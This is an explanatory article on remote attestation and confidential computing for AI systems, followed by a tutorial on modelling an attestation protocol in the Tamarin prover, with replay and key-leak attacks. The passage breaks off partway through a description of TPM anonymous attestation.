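# Formal verification of attestation protocols with the Tamarin prover: what it can and cannot establish about AI systems

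## What remote attestation is and what it is asked to prove about AI systems

Remote attestation is a procedure in which one computer sends another signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. The recipient uses the evidence to decide whether to trust the machine, usually before sending it something valuable such as a medical file or a decryption key. AI companies, regulators and researchers now want to use remote attestation to prove facts about AI systems, such as which model produced an answer or whether the company running the model can read its users' prompts.

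An attestation protocol specifies which messages the two machines exchange and what each must check. Mistakes are easy to overlook, so researchers examine these protocols with tools like Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a protocol has a stated property or to find an attack that violates it.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a language model on a rented server to summarise patient notes, and wants to know what the server is running before it sends any. The hospital's computer is the verifier and the server is the attester. (Many papers call the attester a "prover", among them Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*. The word invites confusion, because Tamarin is a prover too.) The exchange goes like this:

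1. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. A trusted component on the server measures the software. That is, it computes a cryptographic hash of the code, and perhaps of configuration files or model weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone changes the input.
3. The server's hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce. The signing key, known as the attestation key, sits inside the hardware and should never leave it. The signed statement is a quote.
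4. The verifier checks the signature on the quote, then follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to a root certificate belonging to the manufacturer.
5. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with its reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software.

If any check fails, the notes stay at the hospital.

A small experiment in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) shows that each check catches a different kind of false evidence. Sokolov used a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements in registers and signs them on request, and put a stand-in for a model's hash in one register. A fresh quote with the expected measurements passed. After Sokolov changed the register, as if someone had swapped the model, the signature was still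 valid but the measurements no longer matched. An old quote, replayed in answer to a new nonce, failed the nonce check. The quote also covered a hash of the AI agent's recorded output, so a forged output failed as well. Because the TPM was emulated, the experiment demonstrates the logic of the checks but nothing about real hardware.

A matching nonce shows that the hardware signed the measurements recently, but not that the measurements themselves are recent. In practice, step 2 often comes first, while the machine is booting, and the hashes are stored until somebody asks for them. The measurements' coverage is also limited. Most of the 40 protocols for groups of devices that Ahmadi and colleagues surveyed measure only the memory that holds the program's instructions, so they would miss an attack that corrupts the program's data while it runs.

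The hospital also needs to know which machine the evidence came from, because a genuine quote can describe a different server from the one at the other end of the connection. The usual remedy is to have the attested software generate a key pair when it starts and include the public key in the quote. The hospital then encrypts its notes to that key, and only the software described in the quote should be able to decrypt them.

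### Who plays which part

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has a common vocabulary for remote attestation called the Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) architecture. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the architecture's roles and messages but does not specify a protocol.

The attester produces evidence, such as a quote. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party acts on that result, for instance by releasing a key. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches to the verifier for the hardware and its keys, and a reference value provider tells the verifier which measurements are acceptable. One organisation can hold several roles, as the hospital above does by being both verifier and relying party.

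When the verifier and the relying party are separate, evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and presents the result to relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier for appraisal.

NVIDIA fills several attestation roles for its H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI work. It makes the device, endorses it and decides what a healthy one looks like. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the H100's attestation in detail. The chain of five certificates ends at NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier keeps its own copy of that root in case the driver on the machine is compromised, and it checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then reads a signed report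 with 64 measurement records and compares them with reference files from another NVIDIA service. This procedure therefore offers very little to somebody who distrusts NVIDIA. Sokolov makes the general point that attestation changes whom or what one has to trust but doesn't remove the need for trust.

### What the hardware hides from its owner

Knowing what the server runs would not help the hospital much if the server's owner could still read the notes from memory, as the owner of an ordinary machine can. Encryption protects data on disk and on the network, but a program has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever controls the operating system can then read it.

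A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to prevent this. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that no software on the host can obtain, and decrypts it only for the workload it belongs to. Intel's SGX, an early TEE, protects part of one program, so developers had to split their applications in two. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX instead protect a whole virtual computer, including its operating system. Existing software runs unchanged in this confidential virtual machine. Both technologies are meant to keep out the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the host's operating system and its administrators.

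Large language models mostly run on GPUs, though, which the processor's protection does not cover. NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode, beginning with the H100 generation. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt the data that passes between them. Gu and colleagues point out that the data has to be plaintext inside the GPU's own memory, because the GPU could not compute on it otherwise. A kind of firewall protects it there by blocking access from the host. The researchers tested part of this protection by reading every position in the GPU's 16-megabyte register space from outside. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 positions still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published an explanation of what they all mean.

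A verifier of such a machine needs two pieces of evidence, one from the processor and one from the GPU. If both are valid, the machine's owner should be unable to read the prompts, the answers or the model's weights. The weights need protection because the company that owns a model often rents its machines from somebody else. The loss of speed is now small. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of about 1–3% when running well-configured models on NVIDIA's newer B200, but 30–40% with some unmodified software. They work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the machines were secure.

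The owner can still switch the machine off. Hardware vendors also exclude physical attacks from what they promise, so their promises don't cover an owner who tampers with the hardware. ANSSI concludes that the technology is a useful extra layer of defence but "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who fear their cloud provider to find another provider or use their own hardware.

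### What people want attested about AI

Users and business customers want proof **that a prompt stays private**, and this is the claim that companies have begun to sell. Many providers already promise "zero data retention" in their contracts, but a contract is not evidence that they keep the promise. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers in November 2026, some of them on requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, then took 125 endpoints off its zero-retention list.

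Cohere has announced a service in which it says neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see a customer's data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). OpenAI began piloting a similar service on November 25, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. Meta makes a comparable claim about Private Processing, its service for WhatsApp messages.

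A much smaller company, sol pbc, has described its checks more concretely. It makes a journal application that can send work to a model in Microsoft's cloud. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the user's device first verifies three things: AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement from a virtual TPM about what the machine booted, and the GPU's evidence. If a check fails, the device sends nothing. The reference values are part of the open-source program on the user's device, so the company cannot change them without visibly shipping a new release to everyone. The virtual TPM, which is software, may be a weak spot. ANSSI complained in October 2025 that customers of confidential virtual machines in the cloud could not review the code of these components.

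Remote attestation may be asked to prove that a particular model produced an answer. A customer who pays for a large model may want to know that the provider has not substituted a cheaper one, and a regulator that approved one version may want to know that the operator still runs it. Sokolov proposes attaching a quote to the signed log that an AI agent keeps of its actions, because the log alone comes from the software whose identity is in doubt. This ties an output to a machine in a given state, but it does not let an outsider recompute the output, since text generation is usually partly random.

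Regulators and, more ambitiously, states that have signed an agreement to limit AI want proof that developers trained or tested a model as they say. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what a developer might prove without revealing the model: that a particular safety test was run and gave a particular result, that a prohibited dataset was not used in training, or that total training compute stayed under a threshold. Researchers call this property attestation, and PAL\*M is a recent property attestation system for language models. The paper judges that attestation on AI chips still needs research and development before governments could rely on it.

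A further difficulty for a treaty is that the machine's owner may be a state. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, including attested inference, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

**Remote attestation can be asked to prove that an agent ran under given rules.** An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending email or running commands. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up "regulatory sandboxes" where companies test AI systems under supervision, and Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, built one using Intel TDX and an H100. For each request, KNOX writes a manifest of the applicable regulations and the permitted tool calls and system calls. A monitor checks every action against the manifest and blocks any that do not fit. Regulators receive a signed record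 of the actions and verdicts but never see the model's weights. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) is about attesting that a safety filter ran, a simpler assurance that an agent's users may want.

### Four questions behind "verified attestation"

When somebody describes one of these systems as verified, the word could be answering any of four questions:

- Is the protocol design sound?
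- Is the code faithful to the design?
- Is the hardware trustworthy?
- Does the measured software do what people want it to do?

Tamarin addresses the question about design. It models an attacker who controls the network, but it mostly has to assume good answers to the other questions. Guttman and Ramsdell's *Understanding Attestation* shows how much can depend on those assumptions. They analysed Intel's SGX attestation with CPSA, a tool broadly similar to Tamarin, and wrote explicit rules for whatever the messages alone could not establish. One rule is roughly that if Intel's server accepts a signature, then Intel made the signing key and nobody has compromised it. With three such rules, CPSA could derive that a successful check implies a real enclave (SGX's word for its protected area) on a real Intel processor. Guttman and Ramsdell state that they offer no evidence that the rules are true,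 and they add in a footnote that a published attack had already falsified the one about the signing key. The derivation was therefore correct, but its conclusion did not hold for SGX at the time.

That hardware failure was serious because anyone who extracts an attestation key can sign whatever measurements they like. Software failures are often harder to see because so much of the code is closed. Gu and colleagues could not assess one of the six routes by which data reaches the H100, because NVIDIA does not publish the software involved. On a route they could inspect, the commands were encrypted but some of the bookkeeping data around them was not, and a hostile host might use that to repeat, drop or reorder commands. A model that treats the link as a single encrypted channel cannot represent such an attack.

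Whether the measured software does what people want is a separate question, and probably the hardest one for AI. A measurement identifies a program but does not evaluate it, so a matching hash reassures the hospital only if someone it trusts has read the code behind the reference value. This is presumably why Cohere plans to open its serving software to auditors. For agents, even reading the code is not enough. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that a TEE will faithfully run whatever code it receives and cannot determine whether an agent's intent was legitimate. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools. KNOX does restrict the tools, but it uses another language model to decide whether an action complies with the EU's data protection law or the American health privacy law. The regulators get good evidence that this model ran and what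 it decided, but they would have to check in another way whether the decision was right.

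## How Tamarin works, shown on a small attestation protocol

Tamarin reads a text file containing a model of a protocol and a list of properties the protocol should have. For each property, it looks for a run in which an attacker violates it. If it finds one, it displays the run. If it can rule out every such run, it has proved the property, but sometimes the search never ends.

Work on Tamarin started in 2010, according to *Modeling and Analyzing Security Protocols with Tamarin, A Comprehensive Guide*, by Basin, Cremers and colleagues. David Basin and Cas Cremers developed it with two PhD students, Simon Meier and Benedikt Schmidt, and released it in 2012. It is open source, and version 1.12.0 came out in March 2026. That month four of its developers received the Levchin Prize for real-world cryptography. Researchers have used Tamarin on TLS 1.3 (the protocol that secures web traffic), 5G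 authentication and Apple's iMessage, and companies including Apple, Amazon and Google now run it on their own designs, according to Loria's *Jannik Dreier his team Awarded the 2026 Levchin Prize for Tamarin Prover* (2026). Loria is the French laboratory where Dreier, one of the winners, works.

### The protocol as four rules

The example keeps only the core of the exchange between the hospital and its server. The verifier sends a nonce *n*. The device returns its measurement *m* and a signature over *n* and *m* made with its attestation key. The verifier already holds the matching public key, so the model needs no certificates. The model also omits the comparison with reference values, which the verifier can make once it knows that *m* is authentic.

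In Tamarin's language the protocol looks like this:

```
theory SmallAttestation
begin

builtins: signing

rule Device_setup:
  [ Fr(~ak) ]
  --[ Setup($D, ~ak) ]->
  [ !Ak($D, ~ak), !Pk($D, pk(~ak)), Out(pk(~ak)) ]

rule Challenge:
  [ Fr(~n) ]
  -->
  [ Waiting($D, ~n), Out(~n) ]

rule Quote:
  [ !Ak($D, ~ak), In(n) ]
  --[ Running($D, n, $m) ]->
  [ Out(<$m, sign(<n, $m>, ~ak)>) ]

rule Accept:
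  [ Waiting($D, ~n), !Pk($D, pkD), In(<m, sig>) ]
  --[ Eq(verify(sig, <~n, m>, pkD), true),
      Commit($D, ~n, m) ]->
  [ ]

restriction Equality:
  "All x y #i. Eq(x, y) @i ==> x = y"
```

The rules work on facts such as `Waiting($D, ~n)`. The Tamarin manual's chapter *Model Specification using Rules* describes the system's state as a bag of facts that starts empty. A rule can fire whenever the bag contains the facts on its left-hand side. Firing removes those facts and adds the ones on the right. Any applicable rule can fire next, so the model covers every possible order of events.

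The rule `Device_setup` models the manufacture of a device. The fact `Fr(~ak)` supplies the device's attestation key, a fresh value that differs from every other fresh value in the run. The tilde marks a variable as fresh, and the dollar sign in `$D` marks a public name, which Tamarin can choose freely. `Out(pk(~ak))` publishes the public key on the network. The rule can fire any number of times, so the number of devices is not fixed.

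`Challenge` is the verifier's first step. It generates a nonce, sends it, and stores `Waiting($D, ~n)` to record the device and the nonce.

`Quote` is the device's answer. `In(n)` takes a message from the network. Because `n` has no tilde, the device can't tell a proper nonce from something an attacker made up, and it signs whatever arrives. The measurement `$m` can be any public name, so the modelled device could be running any software, and the attacker knows every possible measurement value.

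`Accept` consumes the verifier's note, looks up the device's public key, takes a message from the network and checks the signature.

The exclamation mark in `!Ak` and `!Pk` makes these facts persistent, so rules can use them without removing them. A device can therefore sign any number of quotes with one key. `Waiting` has no exclamation mark and is a linear fact. `Accept` consumes it, so the verifier accepts at most one answer per challenge.

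The labels inside the arrows are action facts. They never enter the bag and have no effect on what can happen next. Tamarin records them in a log called the trace, and the properties are statements about this trace. The trace of an undisturbed run contains `Setup(D, ak)`, then `Running(D, n, m)` when the device signs, then `Commit(D, n, m)` when the verifier accepts. It also contains the `Eq` label, which belongs to the signature check.

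`Quote` contains the largest assumption in the model, which is that a device's measurement is whatever the device signs. The model has no separate fact for the software the device is really running, so Tamarin can't find an attack in which the measurement and the software differ. To check for malware that deceives the measuring component, an analyst has to add that component to the model.

### Messages as terms

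Tamarin works in the symbolic model of cryptography, where a message is a term and not a string of bits. The term `sign(<n, m>, ak)` is just the function symbol `sign` applied to a pair and a key, and nothing computes an actual signature. What a signature does comes entirely from an equation. According to Tamarin Prover's *Cryptographic Messages*, the line `builtins: signing` adds this one:

```
verify(sign(x, k), x, pk(k)) = true
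```

Checking a signature with the right message and public key gives `true`. All other checks fail because no equation makes them `true`. In this model, nobody forges a signature by luck, and two different messages never have the same hash. In real cryptography, these events are extremely unlikely, but not impossible. Real signature schemes also have quirks that the equation leaves out, so researchers have built refined models.

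The restriction `Equality` forces the verifier to reject a bad signature, which the equation alone doesn't do. Tamarin disregards every trace that violates a restriction, in this case every trace where the two arguments of an `Eq` label differ. Since `Accept` carries the label `Eq(verify(...), true)`, only the traces in which the check succeeded remain.

Restrictions are convenient but require care, because Tamarin assumes them without proof. If an analyst added a restriction that `Device_setup` fires only once, Tamarin might finish the proofs faster, but they would not cover runs with two devices.

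Users can add equations for other kinds of cryptography, but Tamarin's method is correct only if the equations are convergent and have the "finite variant property". Equations are convergent if simplifying a term with them always ends, and always gives the same result. The finite variant property lets the tool replace reasoning about the equations with a finite list of cases. Tamarin does not check that a user's equations meet these conditions, and equations that don't meet them can produce wrong results without any warning.

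### The attacker as a list of rules

The attacker is the one that Dolev and Yao described in 1983. It controls the network completely but can handle messages only in certain fixed ways. Writing `K(x)` for "the attacker knows *x*", the ways that matter for this protocol are:

```
Out(x)         gives   K(x)             read any message
K(x)           gives   In(x)            deliver any known message
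K(x), K(y)     gives   K(<x, y>)        join messages
K(<x, y>)      gives   K(x), K(y)       take a pair apart
K(x), K(k)     gives   K(sign(x, k))    sign with a known key
K(k)           gives   K(pk(k))         compute a public key
Fr(~x)         gives   K(~x)            make up a random value
(nothing)      gives   K($x)            know all public names
```

Every message passes through the attacker. When a device in the model receives the verifier's nonce, the attacker has already learned the nonce and chosen to pass it on. The attacker can also drop a message by never delivering it, so there is no rule for dropping messages.

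The omissions from the list do as much work as the entries. No rule turns `sign(x, k)` or `pk(k)` into `k`, so a signature never gives away the key. In the `signing` theory no rule recovers the message from its signature either, which is why the device sends `$m` alongside. (Tamarin has a second theory, `revealing-signing`, for schemes where the signature does expose the message.)

The Tamarin manual's tutorial, *Initial Example*, shows these rules in the form the tool uses internally. That form separates messages the attacker has built from messages the attacker has extracted from larger ones. This speeds up the search without changing what the attacker can do.

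Many protocols fail even against an attacker who can't break any cryptography. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (Cortier and Kremer, 2017) uses one of them, the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol, as its running example. Gavin Lowe found a man-in-the-middle attack on it in which the attacker just passes messages between two people who are each following the rules.

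### Three lemmas

In Tamarin, each property to prove is written as a lemma. The verifier in the example needs three properties: the attestation key stays secret, an accepted measurement came from the device in response to this nonce, and no response can be accepted twice. The formulas are slightly simplified from the templates in Tamarin Prover's *Property Specification*.

```
lemma key_secrecy:
  "All D ak #i. Setup(D, ak) @i
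     ==> not (Ex #j. K(ak) @j)"

lemma agreement:
  "All D n m #i. Commit(D, n, m) @i
     ==> (Ex #j. Running(D, n, m) @j & j < i)"

lemma injective_agreement:
  "All D n m #i. Commit(D, n, m) @i
     ==> (Ex #j. Running(D, n, m) @j & j < i
          & not (Ex D2 #i2. Commit(D2, n, m) @i2
                            & not (#i2 = #i)))"
```

`All` means "for all", `Ex` means "there exists", and `@i` places a label at time *i* in the trace. So `agreement` means that whenever the verifier accepts measurement *m* from device *D* for nonce *n*, *D* signed exactly that *n* and *m* at some earlier time. `injective_agreement` also requires that no other acceptance has the same *n* and *m*.

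The condition `j < i` is redundant, as Wilson, Asplund and Johansson prove in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*. Their argument is that if a protocol allowed a trace in which the device signed only after the verifier had accepted, the attacker could end the run right after the acceptance by dropping all later messages. The shortened trace would contain an acceptance but no signing, so it would violate the lemma even without the condition.

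### Which kind of agreement this is

"Authentication" can mean several things, and a proof is only as useful as the version it proves. Lowe put four versions in order of strength in 1997, and most Tamarin analyses use his list. Each one starts from the moment when *A* finishes a run, apparently with *B*:

- Aliveness: *B* has run the protocol at some time, perhaps with somebody else.
- Weak agreement: *B* has run it, apparently with *A*.
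- Non-injective agreement: in addition, *A* and *B* have the same data.
- Injective agreement: in addition, each run that *A* finishes has its own run by *B*.

The small protocol falls outside this list. Its device can't identify who sent a challenge, and nothing in the signed data names a verifier. An attacker can send the hospital's nonce to the device as its own challenge and forward the answer. From the device's side, the other party was the attacker. Weak agreement therefore fails, and both stronger versions fail with it, even though the hospital and the device agree on *n* and *m*.

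Wilson and colleagues noticed this gap and added "one-way" versions of the two agreement properties, which keep the agreement on data and drop the demand that the device know who asked. They used Tamarin to check four small protocols that separate the properties from one another. The lemmas above are the one-way versions. For remote attestation, the researchers match each property to an attack:

| Property | What it guarantees when the verifier accepts *D* | Attack it addresses |
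|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | *D* has run the protocol at some time | Another device poses as *D* |
| One-way non-injective agreement | *D* produced exactly this data | Somebody alters the measurement on its way |
| One-way injective agreement | Each acceptance has its own run by *D* | Somebody replays an old quote |
| Recent one-way injective agreement | *D*'s run took place after the verifier's challenge | Somebody collects a quote in advance |

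Aliveness is very little on its own. *D* might have run the protocol a year ago with different software.

The last attack, a "preplay", needs a predictable nonce. Suppose the verifier used a counter. An attacker could ask the healthy device to sign the next number, infect the device, and hand over the stored quote when the verifier reached that number. Each acceptance would still have its own run, so injective agreement wouldn't exclude the attack. A fresh nonce prevents it because the device can't sign the nonce before the verifier generates it. Wilson and colleagues prove more generally that recency follows if a protocol has injective agreement and the initiator starts each run with a new, unpredictable nonce.

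They also argue that attestation doesn't need the mutual versions. Their example is a medical device that reports its state and then ends the exchange. If somebody else posed as the verifier, the real verifier would still get the right information. I don't think that argument applies to the hospital, which sends patient notes after the attestation. The hospital has to know that the notes will go to the device that signed, and the small protocol doesn't guarantee that.

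Wilson and colleagues point out that an early Tamarin analysis of TLS 1.3 checked one-way non-injective agreement, so it didn't show that replays are impossible. They stress that this doesn't mean replays work against TLS.

Some properties don't fit this scheme, because no single trace can violate them. For example, if a device's owner wants to stay anonymous, an observer must not be able to tell a run by device 1 from a run by device 2. Tamarin has a separate mode for such properties, which compares two versions of a model and tries to show that the attacker can't distinguish them. The small protocol would fail, because the observer can check the signature against both public keys and see which one verifies it.

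### Following the search by hand

Tamarin doesn't try to derive a lemma from the rules. It negates the lemma and searches for a trace that satisfies the negation, working backwards from the violation, as Basin, Cremers and colleagues, in *Symbolically Analyzing Security Protocols using TAMARIN*, explain. For `agreement`, the trace it looks for contains `Commit(D, n, m)` at some time *i* and no earlier `Running(D, n, m)`. The search goes roughly like this:

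1. Only `Accept` leaves the label `Commit`, so `Accept` fired at time *i*. It needed `Waiting(D, n)`, a public key `!Pk(D, pkD)` and a message `In(<m, sig>)`.
2. The restriction requires `verify(sig, <n, m>, pkD)` to equal `true`. By the signing equation, that happens only if `sig` is `sign(<n, m>, k)` and `pkD` is `pk(k)` for some key *k*.
3. Only `Device_setup` produces a `!Pk` fact. So *k* is an attestation key *ak* that `Device_setup` created for *D*.
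4. The attacker delivered the message, so the attacker knew `sign(<n, m>, ak)`. Either it made that signature or it got it from the network.
5. If the attacker made the signature, it knew *ak*. But the protocol sends *ak* only inside `pk(ak)` and inside signatures, and the attacker can't extract a key from either. This case is impossible.
6. If the signature came from the network, `Quote` sent it, because no other rule sends signatures. `Quote` then fired with the key *ak*, the nonce *n* and the measurement *m*. Since *ak* is fresh, it belongs to *D* and to no other device. So `Quote` left the label `Running(D, n, m)` before time *i*, and the trace was supposed to have no such label. This case is impossible too.

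No cases remain, so no violating trace exists and `agreement` holds. If a case had led to a complete run without a contradiction, Tamarin would have displayed that run as an attack.

The proof of `injective_agreement` continues from here. Suppose the verifier accepted twice with the same *n*. Each acceptance consumed a `Waiting` fact containing *n*. But *n* is fresh, so `Challenge` generated it once and produced only one such fact, and a linear fact can be consumed only once. The two acceptances must therefore be the same event. If the analyst had written `!Waiting` by mistake, `agreement` would still hold, but this step would fail because the attacker could deliver the same quote twice and the verifier would accept it both times.

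Before starting a proof, Tamarin works out where each kind of fact can come from, and it uses the results in steps like 3 and 5. Its proofs can be short. In the manual's tutorial, proofs for a two-message protocol of about this size take between 5 and 15 steps per lemma. In interactive mode, the user can watch the partial run grow as a graph and choose which open question to pursue next.

### Without the nonce

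Now delete the nonce. The verifier sends a fixed request, the device signs only *m*, and the labels become `Running(D, m)` and `Commit(D, m)`. The attacker can do the following:

1. `Device_setup`: device *D* receives its key.
2. `Challenge`: the verifier asks *D* for a quote.
3. `Quote`: *D*, which is running approved software, signs *m*. The trace records `Running(D, m)`, and the attacker keeps a copy of the quote.
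4. `Accept`: the verifier receives the quote. The trace records `Commit(D, m)`.
5. `Challenge`: some time later the verifier asks again. Somebody has infected *D* in the meantime, and the attacker withholds the request from it.
6. `Accept`: the attacker delivers the old quote. The trace records `Commit(D, m)` a second time.

The verifier accepts twice but the device runs only once, so injective agreement fails. Plain agreement on *m* still holds because *D* did sign *m* once. An analyst who had proved only `agreement` would have seen the lemma verified for a protocol that lets an infected machine pass as healthy.

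Tamarin might well report a less interesting counterexample than the replay. Its usual formula for injective agreement requires that no two acceptances share the same data, which is stricter than requiring a separate device run for each acceptance. If the verifier asks twice and an unchanged device honestly answers twice, the trace contains `Commit(D, m)` twice and the lemma fails without an attacker. The manual therefore recommends including a fresh value in the data. To isolate the replay, the analyst can test recency by giving each of the verifier's runs an identifier, labeling its start, and requiring that *D* signed between the start and the acceptance. The replay fails this test, while two honest runs pass.

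### When the key leaks

So far the attestation key has been safe by construction, since no rule ever lets it out. Real keys do leak, and a reveal rule adds that possibility to the model:

```
rule Reveal_ak:
  [ !Ak(D, ak) ] --[ Reveal(D) ]-> [ Out(ak) ]
```

The rule can fire for any device at any time. It doesn't represent how the attacker got the key, so the model treats bribing a factory worker and probing the memory bus the same way.

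With this rule in the model and the nonce restored, `key_secrecy` and `agreement` are both false. The attack on `agreement` takes four events. `Device_setup` creates *D*, and `Reveal_ak` gives *D*'s key to the attacker. `Challenge` sends a nonce, which the attacker signs together with the measurement the verifier expects. `Accept` then fires, although *D* has signed nothing. Step 5 of the search is no longer impossible, because the attacker can now learn *ak*.

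No protocol of this kind could survive the theft of its signing key, so the fault lies with the lemma, which demands too much. The usual repair adds an exception:

```
lemma agreement_unless_revealed:
  "All D n m #i. Commit(D, n, m) @i
     ==> (Ex #j. Running(D, n, m) @j & j < i)
       | (Ex #r. Reveal(D) @r & r < i)"
```

The vertical bar means "or". Whenever the verifier accepts, either *D* signed the data or somebody had already revealed *D*'s key. In the new search, step 5 leads to a `Reveal(D)` before time *i*, which the negated lemma forbids, so the proof succeeds again.

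The exception covers only leaks of *D*'s key that happen before the verifier accepts the quote (`r < i`). A later leak therefore doesn't cast doubt on that quote, and the lemma still protects *D* when the attacker holds the keys of every other device. A looser exception, such as "or somebody revealed some device's key", would be easier to satisfy and would weaken the guarantee considerably, so this line is worth reading closely in any published proof.

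Analysts can also add reveal rules for several secrets and check which lemmas still hold under which leaks. Basin and colleagues describe analyses that identified the weakest assumptions under which each security property of key-exchange protocols still held.

### A lemma can hold because nothing happens

Suppose the analyst mistakenly has `Accept` check the signature over `<m, ~n>`, while the device signs `<n, $m>`. No honest quote will pass. Without a reveal rule, the verifier never accepts anything, so the label `Commit` never appears in any trace. Tamarin still proves both agreement lemmas, because they begin "whenever the verifier accepts" and that condition is never met.

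The guard against this is an executability lemma, which asks for the existence of a successful run:

```
lemma executable:
  exists-trace
  "Ex D n m #i. Commit(D, n, m) @i
     & not (Ex #r. Reveal(D) @r)"
```

With the keyword `exists-trace`, Tamarin instead has to find one trace that fits the description, and the lemma fails if there is none. It fails in the model with the slip, so the analyst knows that something is wrong.

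The last line of the lemma is easy to forget. Once the model has a reveal rule, the attacker can steal the key and sign the pair in the wrong order, which makes `Accept` fire. Without the last line, that trace would satisfy `executable`. `agreement_unless_revealed` would also hold, because each acceptance follows a leak. Tamarin would therefore report both lemmas as verified, even though no honest device can complete the protocol.

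Badly chosen restrictions can cause the same trouble by discarding every interesting trace. Since version 1.8.0, Tamarin has automatically warned about rules that need a fact no other rule produces, according to Tamarin Prover's *Releases*. It can't catch the swapped pair, because every fact is present and only the order of two terms is wrong. A successful executability lemma shows only that one run of the intended kind exists, so a model with several modes, such as booting and updating firmware, needs a check for each.

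### What a proof covers, and why there may not be one

A finished proof of `agreement` covers any number of devices, verifiers and runs, interleaved in any order, with the attacker taking part throughout. Testing can't establish this, and neither can a tool that explores all runs up to a fixed size, because an attack might exceed that size. The backward search can, because it works by deriving what any violating run would have to contain, without enumerating runs. The six steps above therefore apply to a trace of any length.

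Tamarin's search may not end, because the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every protocol and property. Basin and colleagues list 22 selected results of Tamarin's automatic mode in their 2017 overview. It found a proof or an attack in 21 of the cases, taking between a tenth of a second and just under two minutes. In the remaining case, a key-exchange protocol called TS3-2004, it did not terminate, which leaves open whether the protocol is secure.

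Loops are a common cause of non-termination. Suppose the example stored the device's software state in a linear fact, and an update rule consumed that fact and produced a new one. When Tamarin searches for the source of the state, it finds the update rule. That rule consumes an earlier state, which might have come from an earlier update, and so on. The cryptographer David Wong shows the effect with two rules, one that creates a fact and another that consumes it and produces it again. A model of a TPM can contain the same kind of loop, because the TPM's registers change with every measurement.

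Where state doesn't change, persistent facts avoid the problem, which is one reason for writing `!Ak` and not `Ak`. Where it does change, the analyst can supply a helper lemma, such as "every device state goes back to a setup". Tamarin proves the lemma by induction, showing that it holds for the empty trace and that each further step preserves it. Later proofs can then go directly to the setup instead of working back through the updates. Tamarin Prover's *Precomputation* describes a special kind of helper lemma, the sources lemma, which the tool proves and applies before the main search to narrow down where messages can have come from.

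In the slides for *Automatic generation of sources lemmas in Tamarin* (Dreier, 2021), one of the maintainers concedes that Tamarin's automatic mode "often fails", even on relatively simple examples, and more often than the rival tool ProVerif. One of the main reasons is that Tamarin can't always determine what an attacker might extract from a message with unknown contents. Dreier and two colleagues therefore extended Tamarin to generate suitable sources lemmas automatically, which works in most such cases.

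Large models usually need guidance about the order of the search as well. At each point there are several open questions, such as where a fact came from or how the attacker learned a key, and a bad choice of which to pursue can send the tool into an avoidable loop. Tamarin Prover's *Advanced Features* lists built-in rankings of these questions, and users can write their own as external scripts or in a small language inside the model file. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) reports on a neural network that learns from completed parts of proofs which step to try next. On 16 case studies, it found more proofs automatically than Tamarin's standard search, and its proofs were shorter than those found with rankings written by experts.

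None of this help weakens the result. Tamarin proves the helper lemmas before relying on them, and a script or neural network only chooses which question Tamarin works on next, so a bad choice wastes time but can't make Tamarin prove a false lemma. Someone checking a published Tamarin proof can therefore skip most of the proof and concentrate on the rules, the restrictions, the exceptions in the lemmas and the executability checks.

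## TPM and phone attestation: how the result depends on the attacker assumed

In the small protocol, an attacker who steals one device's key cannot use it against the other devices. An international standard for TPMs lacked this property. Researchers found this with Tamarin by giving the attacker one chip's key and checking whether the other chips remained secure.

### Anonymous attestation with a TPM

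Every TPM has an endorsement key from the factory that identifies the chip. If a laptop signed its quotes with that key, every service it attested to could recognise it. One remedy is a certificate authority that certifies new attestation keys and promises not to reveal which chip they belong to. Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) removes the need for that promise by having an issuer admit the chip to a group, after which the chip signs as an anonymous member.

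Whitefield, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Symbolic Analysis of ECC-based Direct Anonymous Attestation*, modelled the version of direct anonymous attestation that the ISO/IEC 20008-2 standard calls Mechanism 4. This version uses points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply a point *P* by a number *x*, written [*x*]*P*, but recovering *x* from the result is infeasible.

A TPM joins the group like this:

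1. The issuer picks a nonce *n* and a temporary key *k*, encrypts both to the TPM's public endorsement key, and sends them.
2. The TPM decrypts them. It derives its long-term secret *t* and computes *Q* = [*t*]*P*. It also picks a random number *u* and computes *U* = [*u*]*P*.
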